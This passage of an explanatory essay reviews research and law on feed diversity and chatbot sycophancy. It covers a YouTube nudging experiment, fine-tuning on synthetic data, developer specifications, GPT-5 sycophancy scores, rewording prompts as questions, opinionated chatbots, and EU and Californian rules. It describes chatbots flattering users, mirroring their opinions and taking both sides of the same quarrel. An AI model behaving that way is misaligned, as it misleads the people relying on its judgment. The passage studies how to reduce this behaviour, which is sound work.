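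The political variety of the recommendations fell by about the same amount with and without sliders. Someone can move to the centre and still lose variety, for example by replacing a mix of left-wing and right-wing articles with centrist ones. But the sliders made people more aware of how little variety they were getting, which is useful even if they choose not to change it.

### Choosing for people

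Yu, Haroon and colleagues (2024), in *Nudging recommendation algorithms increases news consumption and diversity on YouTube*, changed the data that the recommender learned from. They recruited 2,142 frequent YouTube users, of whom 1,188 watched enough videos to be included in the analysis. In one group, a browser extension played a news video in a hidden tab every ten minutes for two weeks. Half of the videos came from centrist outlets, a quarter from left-leaning outlets and a quarter from right-leaning outlets. A second group saw a banner about the benefits of news, and a third saw no change.

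| Group with hidden news videos | Before | During | Week after |
|---|---|---|---|
| News as a share of recommendations | 7.9% | 16.4% | 19.0% |
| News as a share of videos watched | 4.5% | 18.7% | 8.7% |

The banner had no detectable effect on how much news people watched, perhaps because most participants already thought news was important. The hidden videos also moved recommendations towards the political centre. On a scale where positive numbers are conservative, the average for very conservative users fell from 0.35 to 0.24. These users still chose videos that were more conservative than the ones YouTube recommended.

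More news did not measurably change people's political participation, their ability to tell true claims from false ones, or their affective polarisation. Two weeks may have been too short, and the researchers did not measure some things that news might affect, such as interest in local problems. So the study is good evidence that a platform can broaden what people watch, but not that this makes them less polarised.

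The intervention did not reduce people's use of YouTube, which weakens the argument that platforms must choose between variety and business. But someone has to decide which outlets count as reliable and balanced. Yu and colleagues used ratings from a media-monitoring company, and they compare their approach to offering soup to someone who wants cake for dinner. Critics could reply that adults are entitled to choose what they watch. That objection is weaker if users can switch the intervention off, although the people with the narrowest feeds may be the most likely to do so.

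### Training chatbots to hold their ground

Developers can teach a chatbot to disagree by changing its training examples. *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models* (2023) fine-tuned models on artificial examples in which the user's opinion had no bearing on whether a claim was true. The models repeated users' opinions less often and became less likely to agree with incorrect sums. The method worked best when the researchers removed claims that the model could not correctly label as true or false. A model can hardly learn to favour the truth over a user's opinion if it cannot identify the truth, which may be one reason why mirroring is harder to reduce in personal advice than in arithmetic.

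Leading developers now publish how they want their models to behave. OpenAI's Model Spec has a section headed "Don't be sycophantic", which asks for honest feedback instead of constant praise, and for facts that stay the same however the user phrases a question. The constitution that Anthropic published for Claude in January 2026 asks the model to avoid flattery and not to encourage reliance that goes against a person's real interests. Both documents allow tact and emotional support.

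Models do not always meet these aims. OpenAI reported that it had scored replies for sycophancy and used the scores as a reward when training GPT-5. On the company's own test, the average score fell from 0.145 for GPT-4o to 0.052 for GPT-5. But GPT-5 still sided with both parties in some of ELEPHANT's disputes. Training has reduced the problem, but a model that does well on one measure may still do poorly on another.

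### Turning statements into questions

Users and developers can also reduce sycophancy without retraining the model. In *Ask Don't Tell*, Dubois, Ududec and colleagues (2026) wrote 40 debatable questions about hobbies, relationships, mental health and medicine, such as whether couples with the same mother tongue have stronger bonds. They rewrote each one as a statement, a belief and a firm conviction, among other versions, and sent them all to GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

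Replies to questions showed almost no sycophancy. Sycophancy scores for other wordings averaged 24 percentage points higher and rose with the user's certainty. "I am convinced that…" produced more sycophancy than "I believe that…", which produced more than a plain statement. A question gives the model less information about what the user wants to hear, so the model has less to mirror.

The researchers then had models turn statements into questions before answering. The table shows their statistical estimates converted into the odds of a more sycophantic score.

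| What happens to the user's statement | Odds of a higher score, compared with no change |
|---|---|
| No change | 1 |
| The model gets an instruction not to be sycophantic | 0.54 |
| The model restates it as a question, then answers | 0.38 |
| One model restates it, and another sees only the question | 0.19 |

The last method probably works best because the answering model never sees the user's opinion. Changing "I believe" to "the user believes" had a smaller effect than the plain instruction, which fits the mixed results for third-person rewriting on ELEPHANT.

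The test used single messages written by a model, and models graded the replies. It did not cover long accounts of real quarrels. If someone writes two paragraphs about their sister's faults and then asks "Was I wrong to shout at my sister?", the chatbot still has only one side of the story, even though the message ends with a question. Rewording can also remove signs that someone may need comfort. A balanced answer to a general question about visiting parents would be a poor reply to someone who wrote "I believe I should have visited my father more before he died". Dubois and colleagues warn that rewording can lose empathy and alter meaning, and they suggest exceptions where people want reassurance.

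### Opponents and several voices

A chatbot could instead argue against its user on purpose. In *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (Song, Yang and colleagues, 2026), 83 people each talked to a GPT-3.5 chatbot about whether economic growth helps environmental protection. The chatbot opposed them, supported them or gave both sides. Each person then discussed the same subject with a research assistant, who disagreed at first and gradually moved towards consensus.

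| Chatbot | Changed position after the chatbot | Trust in the chatbot (1–7) | Later turns that expressed agreement with the person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opposing | 59% | 4.56 | 31% |
| Both sides | 31% | 5.49 | 39% |
| Supporting | 33% | 5.17 | 49% |

The opposing chatbot changed more minds than the balanced one, but people trusted it less. Whether they ended up with better opinions is unclear, because the chatbot opposed whatever they thought. It even changed sides when they did, which some found unreliable. The opposing and supporting chatbots showed no statistically significant difference in how many people changed position.

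The last column is some evidence against the worry that agreeable chatbots make people harder to get along with. People who had talked to the supporting chatbot expressed agreement with the research assistant more often than those who had faced an opponent, perhaps because they had picked up the chatbot's polite style. But this was one text conversation with a stranger about a fairly abstract subject. The analysis also counted each turn separately, although many came from the same person, which makes the difference look more certain than it is.

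*Beyond the Monolithic Interface* (Ghosh, Kashif and colleagues, 2026) proposes showing users several personas at once, each with its own outlook, so that no single answer looks final. Someone asking about a quarrel with their sister might see a reply from a loyal friend beside one from the sister's point of view. The researchers based the proposal on a review of other research and did not test it on users. The personas usually come from the same model, so they may share its blind spots. Users could also read only the persona that agrees with them.

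### When should a chatbot disagree?

Developers have a commercial reason to be cautious about reducing mirroring, since people tend to choose a chatbot that agrees with them when they can compare it with others. A chatbot that contradicts everyone is no more informative than one that agrees with everyone, because neither one's replies depend on whether the user is right. The disapproving chatbot in Cheng and colleagues' experiment had this fault.

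A useful chatbot has to object selectively, and it will sometimes get this wrong. Suppose 100 people ask about a quarrel and 30 of them are in the wrong. A chatbot that always agrees wrongly reassures those 30. One that judges 80% of cases correctly in each group challenges 24 of the 30 but also wrongly criticises 14 of the other 70. If hearing only one side cuts its accuracy to 60% in each group, it rightly challenges 18 people and wrongly criticises 28.

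Someone has to decide how many unfair criticisms of users to accept for each deserved one. At present this is mostly the developer, whose decision applies to millions of conversations. An unfair criticism may also do more harm to someone whose partner already belittles them than to someone confident, and the chatbot may not know which of them it is talking to. The chatbot can avoid some of these errors by withholding a verdict, asking what the other person would say, and saying that it has heard only one account. But the user then doesn't get a quick answer, and some people will find this evasive.

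### What the law requires

The European Union's Digital Services Act requires platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to offer a version of each recommender that does not rely on profiling. Profiling is the automated use of personal data to assess or predict things about someone. Platforms can comply by, for example, offering a feed of the newest posts from followed accounts. They can keep the personalised version as the default, and the alternative does not have to be varied or balanced.

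In October 2025, an Amsterdam court enforced this right against Meta in a case that the digital-rights group Bits of Freedom brought. The court ordered Meta to give Dutch users of Facebook and Instagram a simple way to choose a feed without profiling, and to stop the apps from switching them back. Meta said it would appeal. The right gives people more control, but the experiments on Facebook and X suggest that switching to a chronological feed would not by itself change most people's politics.

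California has gone further on chatbots with SB 243, a companion chatbot law that took effect in January 2026. It requires operators to have procedures for users who express suicidal thoughts, to disclose that the chatbot is AI where people might otherwise be misled, and to remind children regularly to take a break. People harmed by a violation can sue. The Bennett School's *AI companions are breaking hearts. Policy hasn’t noticed* (2025) doubts that disclosure will achieve much, since people can know they are talking to software and still feel attached to it. The experiments with AI labels add to this doubt, because the labels did not make people less likely to accept a chatbot's verdict.

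A second Californian bill, AB 1064, would have dealt with sycophancy directly. It would have kept children from using companion chatbots that could foreseeably do certain harmful things, including prioritising validation of a child's beliefs or wishes over facts or safety. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in October 2025, writing that the state could not prepare young people for AI "by preventing their use of these tools altogether".

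In September 2026, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed child-safety laws that include limits on chatbot sessions (Lecher, 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*). Shorter sessions reduce the time a child spends with a chatbot that agrees with them, but they do not make the chatbot less likely to agree.

So neither the Digital Services Act's rule on feeds nor SB 243 prohibits chatbots from flattering users, and the bill that explicitly mentioned sycophancy failed. A law against sycophancy would need a definition that a court could apply, but "agreeing too much" is hard to define when the right answer is in dispute. A regulator could instead use ELEPHANT's test of how often a chatbot sides with both parties to the same quarrel. The test would show whether the chatbot's verdict depended on who was asking, though not who was right.
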